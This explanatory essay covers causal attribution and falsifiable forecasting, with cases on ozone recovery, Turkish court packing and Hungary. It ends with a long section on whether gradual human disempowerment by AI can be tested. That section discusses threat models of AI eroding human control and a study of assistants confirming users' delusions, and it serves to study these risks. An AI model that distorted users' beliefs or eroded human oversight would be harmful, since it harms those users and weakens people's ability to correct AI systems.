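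The American Meteorological Society's review of 2016, reposted as Regeneration International's *Explaining Extreme Events from a Climate Perspective*, was the first in its series to find events that were not possible in a pre-industrial climate, including that year's record global heat. When *p*₀ is zero, as it was for these events, the probability of necessity is 100%, but the probability of sufficiency is *p*₁, which may still be small.

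Two people arguing about why a democracy collapsed can both be right. One says it would have survived without its populist president, and the other replies that many countries elect populists and remain democratic. The first is claiming that the president was necessary for the collapse, and the second that electing a populist isn't sufficient to cause one. Forecasters need something closer to sufficiency, because they see the cause first and have to say what will follow.

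If years are independent, the chance of at least one such heatwave in 50 years is about 39% without warming and 87% with it. Over that period, the probability that warming was necessary for at least one to occur falls to about 55%, and the probability that it was sufficient rises to about 79%. Someone who forecasts a slow rise in danger may therefore be confident that the cause will produce the outcome within a lifetime, yet unsure afterwards whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

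A slow trend has no single event to count, so scientists look for a pattern. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) studied ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine and bromine from industrial chemicals open a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica every southern spring. Governments agreed to cut these chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the hole has since shown signs of shrinking. Weather and greenhouse gases also affect ozone, but each influence should produce a different pattern of change by month and altitude.

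The observed pattern of ozone recovery matched the pattern expected from falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals, and natural variability alone was unlikely to have produced it (95% confidence). MIT News describes the study as the first to show with high statistical confidence that the decline in these chemicals is the main reason for the recovery. The 95% is the level of confidence that the signal is real, not the share of the recovery due to the treaty.

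### Courts in a synthetic Türkiye

No physical model can supply *p*₀ for a country's courts, so researchers often compare a declining country with its neighbours. According to EPICENTER's *The Autocracy Playbook*, a think-tank report, Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal index fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023, while the European Union average stayed at about 0.73. If Hungary would otherwise have followed the average, its own politics explain nearly all of the fall. But the average includes old and rich democracies, which may be a poor guide to how Hungary would have fared.

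Synthetic control is a way to build a better comparison. Researchers look for a weighted mix of other countries whose outcomes closely matched those of the country of interest before some event, then use the same mix to estimate what would have happened without the event. Garoupa and Spruk (2024), in *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence*, applied the method to Türkiye. In September 2010, Turkish voters approved constitutional amendments that enlarged both the Constitutional Court, from 11 members to 17, and the council that appoints judges. The amendments let the ruling party, the AKP, fill both bodies with sympathisers, though the government presented them as bringing the country into line with European practice.

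Garoupa and Spruk began with 15 countries and territories in the Mediterranean region. For each measure of judicial independence, a program chose the weights that best reproduced Türkiye's scores from 1987 until the referendum, also taking account of things such as income and civil liberties. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to 100%. For the independence of the highest courts, the best mix was 60% Cyprus, 28% Portugal and 12% North Macedonia. If those three scored 2.0, 2.5 and 0.5 in some later year (invented figures), synthetic Türkiye would score

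(0.60 × 2.0) + (0.28 × 2.5) + (0.12 × 0.5) = 1.96

and if the real Türkiye scored 1.0 that year, the estimated effect would be −0.96.

By the end of the study, Türkiye's score for the highest courts had fallen 1.20 points relative to the mix, or 0.9 standard deviations. The gap was 0.57 on an index from 0 to 1 of how well the courts constrain the government. To check whether chance could produce such gaps, Garoupa and Spruk built a synthetic version of each of the other countries, as if it had held the referendum too. Türkiye's gaps stood out most for court packing, the purging of judges and constraints on the government. There was no clear effect on one measure, whether judges face discipline for misconduct.

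They also tried false dates. When they moved the event to 2002, the year the AKP first won power, the real and synthetic scores stayed close until about 2011. This is good evidence that the decline did not begin when the party took office. It is also more informative than an ordinary change point because it shows when Türkiye departed from the path of similar countries, not just when its score fell.

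Their other false date was 2017, when a second referendum gave the president more power. No mix of other countries could match Türkiye's decline between 2011 and 2017, which Garoupa and Spruk reasonably take as further evidence of a break in 2011. They also conclude that the 2017 referendum had no significant effect, but this does not follow, because by their own standard a synthetic control that fits badly before an event can't measure the event's effect.

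The government also attacked the courts in other ways in the decade after 2010. After prosecutors charged AKP politicians with corruption late in 2013, it removed or reassigned hundreds of judges and prosecutors. After a failed coup in 2016, it purged more than a quarter of all judges and prosecutors. The final gap includes the effects of these attacks. The gap in the independence of the highest courts was not statistically significant in the first few years and became clearer only later. This timing fits better with the referendum making later attacks possible than with it doing most of the damage itself.

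Hindsight may also have affected the scores, because V-Dem's experts who rate or revise an old year already know what the government did to the courts afterwards. If that knowledge led them to date the decline to the famous referendum, synthetic control would show a break there.

### What defeats the method

The main limit is the number of countries. With Türkiye and 15 others, the chance that Türkiye would have the most unusual gap by luck is 1 in 16, or about 6%. That is the lowest possible figure, so the test can never meet the 5% threshold that researchers usually require. Discarding countries with a poor fit, as Garoupa and Spruk do in one comparison, raises the minimum further. They accept anything below 10% to 15%. In another test, they draw a million random samples of comparison countries and get much more impressive significance levels, but every sample still relies on Türkiye's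 single referendum.

With so few candidates, the best mix may also be an odd one. In the comparison of the highest courts, synthetic Türkiye is about 70% richer per person than the real country, because the program gave income almost no weight. The mix is 76% West Bank for purges of judges and 93% Israel for the discipline of judges. Each mix may reproduce Türkiye's past scores well, but a reader who accepts all the results has to accept several different versions of an alternative Türkiye.

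The effects of causes that reinforce each other are harder to separate, and studying more countries would not necessarily help. In Venezuela, corruption and huge backlogs had already discredited the courts by 1999, which made them easier to attack. In a hypothetical example, courts have a 2% chance of losing their independence if they are respected and the government doesn't attack them. The chance is 5% if the courts are already discredited or the government attacks them, but not both, and 40% if both are true. When both are true and the courts lose their independence, removing either cause would have cut the chance from 40% to 5%, a reduction of 87.5%. That reduction is each cause's attributable fraction, and the two fractions add up to 175%.

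In such a case, it makes no sense to ask what share of the decline each cause produced. Two forecasters who had named different causes could both claim success, and both would be partly right. Perhaps some of the 210 explanations for the fall of Rome are compatible in this way. The forecasters could test their theories against each other only in countries that had one cause without the other.

Effects can also cross borders. *Dismantling Democracy* describes Hungary as a template for the authoritarian turn in Poland. If a researcher included Poland in a synthetic Hungary, any decline Poland copied from Hungary would be counted as decline that would have happened in Hungary anyway. For example, if copying lowered the mix's score by 0.10, Hungary's fall of 0.45 would look like an effect of 0.35.

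Garoupa and Spruk recommend leaving out any country that went through similar backsliding, and name Hungary, Poland and Russia as unsuitable for comparison with Türkiye. This prevents the error above but can create the opposite one. Suppose a financial crisis weakened courts in many countries. If researchers exclude the countries where it did the most damage, the remaining ones will look healthy, and Türkiye's decline will seem to have entirely domestic causes. Researchers can report results with and without the doubtful countries, but if the two differ a lot, they can't tell from the data alone which to believe.

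### Warnings that people heeded

Some forecasts fail because people believe them and act to prevent what was forecast. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial gases, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. An early estimate of the eventual loss was 15% to 18%. Governments then restricted the gases, and the worst losses did not happen. Someone looking only at the outcome might conclude that the chemists had exaggerated.

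Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without the restrictions. They used a model that combines atmospheric chemistry with winds and temperatures, and let production of the chemicals grow by 3% a year from 1974. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. By then, the midday summer sun in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere would cause a perceptible sunburn in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

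Because nobody can observe the avoided world, researchers have to check the model against the real one. When Newman and colleagues ran it with the actual quantities of the chemicals, the results agreed well with measurements of ozone and chlorine, although total ozone was slightly too high and the ring of cold winds around Antarctica lasted too long. A second, simpler model with different chemistry and physics gave similar results for the avoided world. The observed recovery is a further check, because the same chemistry predicts that ozone will decline when chlorine rises and recover when it falls. If chlorine had fallen for decades and the ozone layer had kept thinning at the same rate, that would have been strong evidence against the original warning.

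The figure for 2065 is less secure than the one for 2020 because it depends on simulating far more chlorine than anyone has measured. Unexpectedly, simulated ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere held steady until about 2053 and then collapsed within five years. Newman and colleagues also fixed the sea temperatures in advance. CFCs are greenhouse gases, so the simulated oceans were too cold for a world with so many of them.

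The assumption of 3% growth is of a different kind, because chemistry doesn't determine how much refrigerant people will buy. At that rate, factories in 2065 would produce almost 15 times as much as in 1974. The rate is cautious compared with the 12% to 17% annual growth before 1974, but it is still a guess about society, much like the guesses about Turkish courts. The simulation is therefore good evidence of how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy, but not of how much chlorine there would have been without the treaty.

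A single season can be misleading. The World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which attributes its size mainly to unusually strong and persistent winds around Antarctica. Scientists can test this explanation because they measure those winds separately from the ozone and know how cold, isolated air speeds up ozone destruction.

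WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the 2022 scientific assessment's estimate that, under current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 across most of the world. This recovery forecast will have failed long before 2066 if chlorine keeps falling but the ozone holes of the 2040s are, after adjusting for the effect of winds, no smaller on average than those of the 2010s.

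Hungary offers no comparable test. *Why Orbán lost* (European Pravda, 2026) notes that the country served for years as proof that leaders could make democratic backsliding last, until voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026. Suppose a political scientist had warned in 2018 that Hungarians would soon be unable to vote their government out. The warning may have been wrong because Orbán was always removable, or it may have been right and he lost because people at home and abroad took such warnings seriously and acted.

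Explanations of the decline differ. European Pravda emphasises slow economic growth and a challenger who could unite the discontented. Lawfare treats pressure from Brussels and the decision of other European centre-right parties to break with Orbán as crucial. The political scientist interviewed in Gultasli's *Dr. Folsz* stresses civic mobilisation, credible leadership and inventive opposition tactics. The 2018 warning looks mistaken if slow growth was the main cause, but if foreign pressure was, the warning may have helped prevent what it predicted. These causes could also have reinforced each other, and nobody can rerun the election without pressure from Brussels to test its effect.

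The forecaster could have made part of the warning testable by stating it conditionally. They might have given the government an 80% chance of surviving the 2026 election if Europe did nothing and 50% if it applied serious pressure. If Europe then applied serious pressure and the government lost, the 50% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.25, but the 80% forecast couldn't be scored because its condition wasn't met. With ozone, a model that has passed other tests can estimate the outcome that wasn't observed, but here the only estimate is the forecaster's own.

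People who think the warnings saved Hungarian democracy can still say in advance what they expect to happen next. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* reports that, over the past thirty years, 90% of democracies that recovered from capture by an autocratic government suffered another autocratic episode within five years. If Hungary does too, its voters will have removed a government in 2026 without ending the decline.

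## Can a gradual loss of human control to AI be forecast or refuted?

In April 2026 Hungarians voted out a government that had spent sixteen years making itself hard to remove. A government that wanted to ignore such a result would need officials, soldiers and taxpayers to go along with it. Some researchers worry that AI could take over so much of the work people do that governments and companies would no longer need their cooperation. Elections might continue, but their results would matter less. Others worry that many small harms from AI will add up until society can't survive a crisis.

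### Many small harms and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse without any single system seizing power. This accumulative risk has five steps:

1. Many separate AI systems cause local harms, such as fraud, false news and job losses.
2. The harms spread to whatever depends on the systems they damage.
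3. Harms from different sources make each other worse.
4. Society recovers less well from each new shock.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments busy with their own emergencies can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

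This scenario is slow weakening followed by a trigger, like the house on the hillside. Observers could see the first step early by counting incidents, and could trace some of the second. The third is hard to tell from coincidence, and nobody can observe the fifth in advance. The fourth would be the most useful to measure. If hospitals and power companies took longer each year to recover from outages of similar size, that would support the hypothesis. Steady recovery times over a decade in which AI incidents multiplied would count against it.

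Kasirzadeh answers the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to track by arguing that taking them seriously would show people what to monitor. That is a good reason to start monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitoring would work. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how to identify early warning signs.

### Influence that fades without a trigger

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a final shock. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work and thought. That dependence gives people influence even when they aren't trying to steer anything.

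A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to live on taxes on AI profits.

| Step in the argument | Could people observe it early? |
|---|---|
| AI replaces people's work and judgement because it is cheaper or better | Yes, in wages, hiring and spending |
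| Companies, governments and cultural producers need people less | Partly, for example in tax revenue and staffing |
| People lose influence over what these systems do | Only with new measurements |
| AI pursues existing harmful incentives, such as addictive entertainment, more effectively | Partly, in particular products |
| Losses in one area cause losses in others | Late, and the cause would be hard to establish |
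| People can no longer regain their influence | Probably only afterwards |

The fifth step is a reply to the hope that governments will protect people from the market. Suppose the state supports everyone whom AI puts out of work. These people keep their income but now depend on the state for it. Because the state depends on them less than before, they lose some of their power to object if it later treats them badly.

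Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity. Either could happen gradually, so someone would have to choose the point at which influence counts as lost.

The argument also assumes that people now have a good deal of influence. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the rest of the framework needs re-examining if Kulveit and colleagues have misjudged how well today's institutions serve people. If those institutions already serve people badly, people have less influence to lose, and some of the decline they later blame on AI may predate it.

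### What the proposed metrics would measure

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, AI's share, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. Labour's share has the best historical data. In the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a fall to 45% would be hard to dismiss as noise. But it measures what people earn from work, and people can also have influence as owners or voters. The fraction of decisions that AI makes is a more direct measure of influence, but companies don't routinely publish it. Measuring it would also require a rule for who made the decision when a manager approves a supplier that an AI system recommended.

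The cultural metrics include the share of widely consumed content made mainly by people, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. These metrics could mislead in both directions. A director who uses AI to make the film she imagined has gained influence over culture, but her film would lower the human share. A songwriter who works alone but writes whatever a recommendation algorithm favours would raise it.

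The proposed political measures are how complex laws are, what part AI plays in courts, policy and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Complexity is a weak indicator because AI can also explain a complicated law to the people it affects, and a one-page law could put AI in charge of a whole ministry. The effectiveness of democracy is a much more direct measure of human control, but measuring it brings back the dispute over whether experts' standards have changed.

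### The same figure, two readings

The main objection to these metrics is that heavy use of AI may empower people as easily as disempower them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code. They may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting more of what they want done.

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). One of them might be a tenant who could never have afforded a lawyer and uses ChatGPT to find the flaw in an eviction notice. Another might be a housing official who pastes each tenant's file into ChatGPT and signs whatever it returns. The total counts them both the same way, even though the tenant has gained influence over a decision and the official has given it up.

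Forecasters also interpret AI adoption differently. McCaslin and colleagues asked whether AI would do large-scale purchasing without human involvement by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, a senior executive at a large company said that AI handled at least 40% of its purchasing. If this happened, four experts who were worried about AI would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 1.6 on average, while eight superforecasters would leave theirs almost unchanged.

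The forum post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and with tests of whether human overseers are rubber-stamping decisions. A tester could slip decisions with obvious errors into an official's queue and count how many the official catches. This would measure influence much more directly than counting users does. A reply to the post warns that the test would still miss some failures, such as when an official notices an error but says nothing for fear of liability.

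### Progress towards an index

There is still no accepted index of disempowerment. In a follow-up post, Raymond D (2025), one of Kulveit's co-authors, listed indicators among the unfinished work and called them the project he most wished he could do but was not pursuing. The website *Tracking AI Influence* now gathers metrics for the economy, culture and society. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues work towards a combined measure in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, but theirs concerns how much power different groups have to shape AI rather than how much power people have kept.

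The most direct attempt is *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. It looks at decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Suppose five people on a lending committee decide by majority. Any three can settle a case, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems take two of the five seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. The three remaining people can still outvote the AI systems, but only if they all agree.

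This captures a loss that user counts would miss, and it works for a court as well as a company. It is harder to apply where AI has no formal vote. Moon and Boudreaux recognise that AI can also gain power by choosing which options reach the people who decide. If an AI system cuts 500 loan applications to ten, the committee may still be all human even though the AI has already rejected 490 of them. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This would also describe a human dictatorship, so an index would have to report who belongs to the coalition.

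Others start from the individual. One formal measure, empowerment, reflects how many different outcomes a person's actions can reliably produce. Four actions with four distinct results give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and four actions that all lead to the same result give 0. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that this measure ignores what the person wants. If an AI adviser leaves someone with two outcomes instead of four, the score falls to 1 bit, even if they would never have chosen the two that disappeared. Another measure, POWER, averages how well a person could do across many possible goals. It requires an assumption about which goals are likely, and it gives a high score to someone who gets rich whatever they do, even though that person controls nothing.

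### What people hand over in conversation

The largest body of direct evidence concerns individuals. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. In the study, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Researchers can seldom tell someone's real values from a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when an assistant confirms a delusion or writes every message a user sends to a romantic interest.

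An AI model rated each relevant conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, from none to severe. Severe ratings were most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm, with people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretting a message or another step they had taken on the AI's advice in 0.018%.

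At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. But rates this low are sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers compared its ratings with people's and found that over 95% were within one level, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. They warn against treating the rates as precise. The figures for actual harm may be too low, because people who regret following advice don't always report it afterward.

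To measure the trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't explain the whole increase. Signs of actual harm increased over the summer and then fell back.

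A change in who gives ratings could explain much of the rise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about faulty answers. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7% (50 of 700), with no change in how people use AI for personal matters. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and don't claim to know the cause.

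Their finding about approval matters more for gradual disempowerment. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others. This was also true where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but not where they had come to regret what they did. The finding supports one step in Kulveit's argument, since a company that trained its AI only to please users could end up encouraging dependence.

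The study is weak evidence about society as a whole. By its definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values is empowered. An entire population could lose its influence over the economy and the state yet still score well, provided everyone understood what had happened. Conversely, millions of people could take bad romantic advice from a chatbot without any effect on who controls the courts. Individual reliance would matter more for society if it pushed many people in the same direction, which ratings of single conversations can't show. For example, voters who asked about a tax plan might all hear the same misleading argument.

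### Locked out by 2030

The question that McCaslin and colleagues found most informative for 2030, the "administrative disempowerment warning shot", comes closer to society-wide loss. It resolves yes if at least one of these things happens in some country by 2030:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their money for a year or more, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
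- In a liberal democracy, they prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months.
- They restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least three months.
- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

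The eight superforecasters gave this an average chance of 16%, and five worried experts gave it 37%. These probabilities are high for something that sounds so drastic, but some of the ways it could happen are less drastic. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over suspected financial crime in 2019/2020, equal to about 1.2% of the population. Most such freezes may be short, and some people have several accounts. Still, if banks let AI make these decisions and many of the freezes lasted a year, the answer could be yes without much change in who controls the economy, and 100 frozen accounts would be enough in a country of 10,000 people.

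The wording also doesn't define what it means for AI to be "responsible". If a dictator orders AI filters to block the opposition's websites, people lose power to the dictator, even though AI does the blocking. The expert who suggested the question had in mind people losing control of their own lives and society responding inadequately. The final criteria don't mention society's response, so a lockout that led to strict new laws and full compensation would count the same as one that everybody ignored.

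The question would miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Everyone could keep their bank account, passport and vote while officials approved whatever AI recommended. Companies could stop hiring people even though employing them was still legal. Voters could all get to the polls but rely for their news on AI systems that a few companies control. The question also wouldn't count losses just below the thresholds in fifty countries, or anything that happens after 2030. A "no" answer in 2030 would therefore be very weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. These gaps are not a flaw in the study by McCaslin and colleagues, who chose the question for what it would reveal about the risk of extinction.

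### What sceptics get right

Sceptics who call gradual disempowerment unfalsifiable have a strong case against its loosest form, which sets no deadline and which a believer could reconcile with almost any economic news. Poverty would be consistent with absolute disempowerment, while Kulveit and colleagues say that in relative disempowerment, growth could mask the shift in power, so prosperity would not count against the claim either. They also warn of harms that people might not recognise in advance.

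A forecast of gradual loss of control can include a probability and dates. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 40% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. If people are still alive in 2051, the odds will shift by a factor of about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6) away from Critch's forecast and towards one that gave this outcome almost no chance. That would weaken his forecast without disproving it. The individual steps in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe can be tested sooner.

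Other sceptics accept that AI will replace a lot of work but expect institutions to adapt. Raymond D lists several of their arguments. People can own shares in AI companies, use trustworthy AI to defend their interests, and vote for redistribution. The economy may also grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. If that share fell from 100% to 20% while the economy grew tenfold, people would be twice as rich. This is a good answer to the fear of poverty but a weaker answer to the fear of losing influence, because whoever controls the other 80% could outspend them on lobbying.

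Many oil states became less responsive to their citizens, which supports Kulveit's argument, but Norway, which Raymond D suggests studying, remained a democracy. It already had strong institutions when the oil money arrived, as many countries have now. Pensioners are also hard to reconcile with the argument, because politicians court them even though they do little paid work. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners vote alongside workers whom the state still needs. Nobody knows what would happen to voting rights in a country that needed hardly any workers.

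*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also points out that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule an AI system, replace it or change the arrangement. So evidence that AI makes most decisions supports only the early steps. The last step, permanent disempowerment, requires evidence that people have tried to take decisions back and failed.

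### Three predictions

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates. Each prediction below should seem much more likely to believers who expect the process to be well under way by the mid-2030s than to sceptics who expect institutions to cope.

| Prediction | Result that would count against sceptics | Result that would count against believers |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption will average less than 60% of US GDP in 2033–2035 | It falls below 60% | It stays near 70% even though labour's share of income has dropped by ten points |
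| Between 2028 and 2033, the share of planted errors that benefits officials catch in AI-drafted decisions will fall by at least 20 percentage points | It falls that far | It holds steady or rises while AI drafts more of the decisions |
| Of the first 20 public bodies in rich democracies that a court orders, from 2028 on, to stop using an AI system, at least five will still be using it a year later | Five or more can't or won't stop | Nearly all stop, including those where AI did most of the work |

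The first prediction tests whether the economy becomes less responsive to what people want. Consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70% of American GDP. If AI takes over much of the work and redistribution succeeds, households will keep spending and the share should hold. A boom in building data centres could also lower the share temporarily, so the prediction uses a three-year average.

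The second needs an audit office to start in 2028 and to keep the planted errors equally hard to spot over time. Officials may relax because the AI has become more reliable, and their decisions could then be better on average. But if they no longer notice serious errors, they have lost some of their ability to correct the system, however good it is on average.

The third question tests whether people can take decisions back. Somebody would have to compile the list of court orders, and the question should be cancelled if there were fewer than 20 by the end of 2033. A shortage could mean that AI was causing few problems or that judges had become reluctant to intervene.

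Suppose a believer gives each of three predictions a 50% chance and a sceptic gives each 10%. Every prediction that comes true shifts the odds towards the believer by a factor of 5, and every one that fails shifts them towards the sceptic by a factor of 1.8. If the predictions were independent, three failures would shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of about 5.8. They aren't independent, because all three depend on how much work AI is doing when they are checked. If AI progress stalled in 2028, all three would probably fail, and believers could fairly say that nobody had tested their claim. They should therefore state now how much AI use would make the test count. One possible threshold, from McCaslin and colleagues' purchasing question, is that S&P 500 companies complete on average 10% of their purchasing without direct human involvement.
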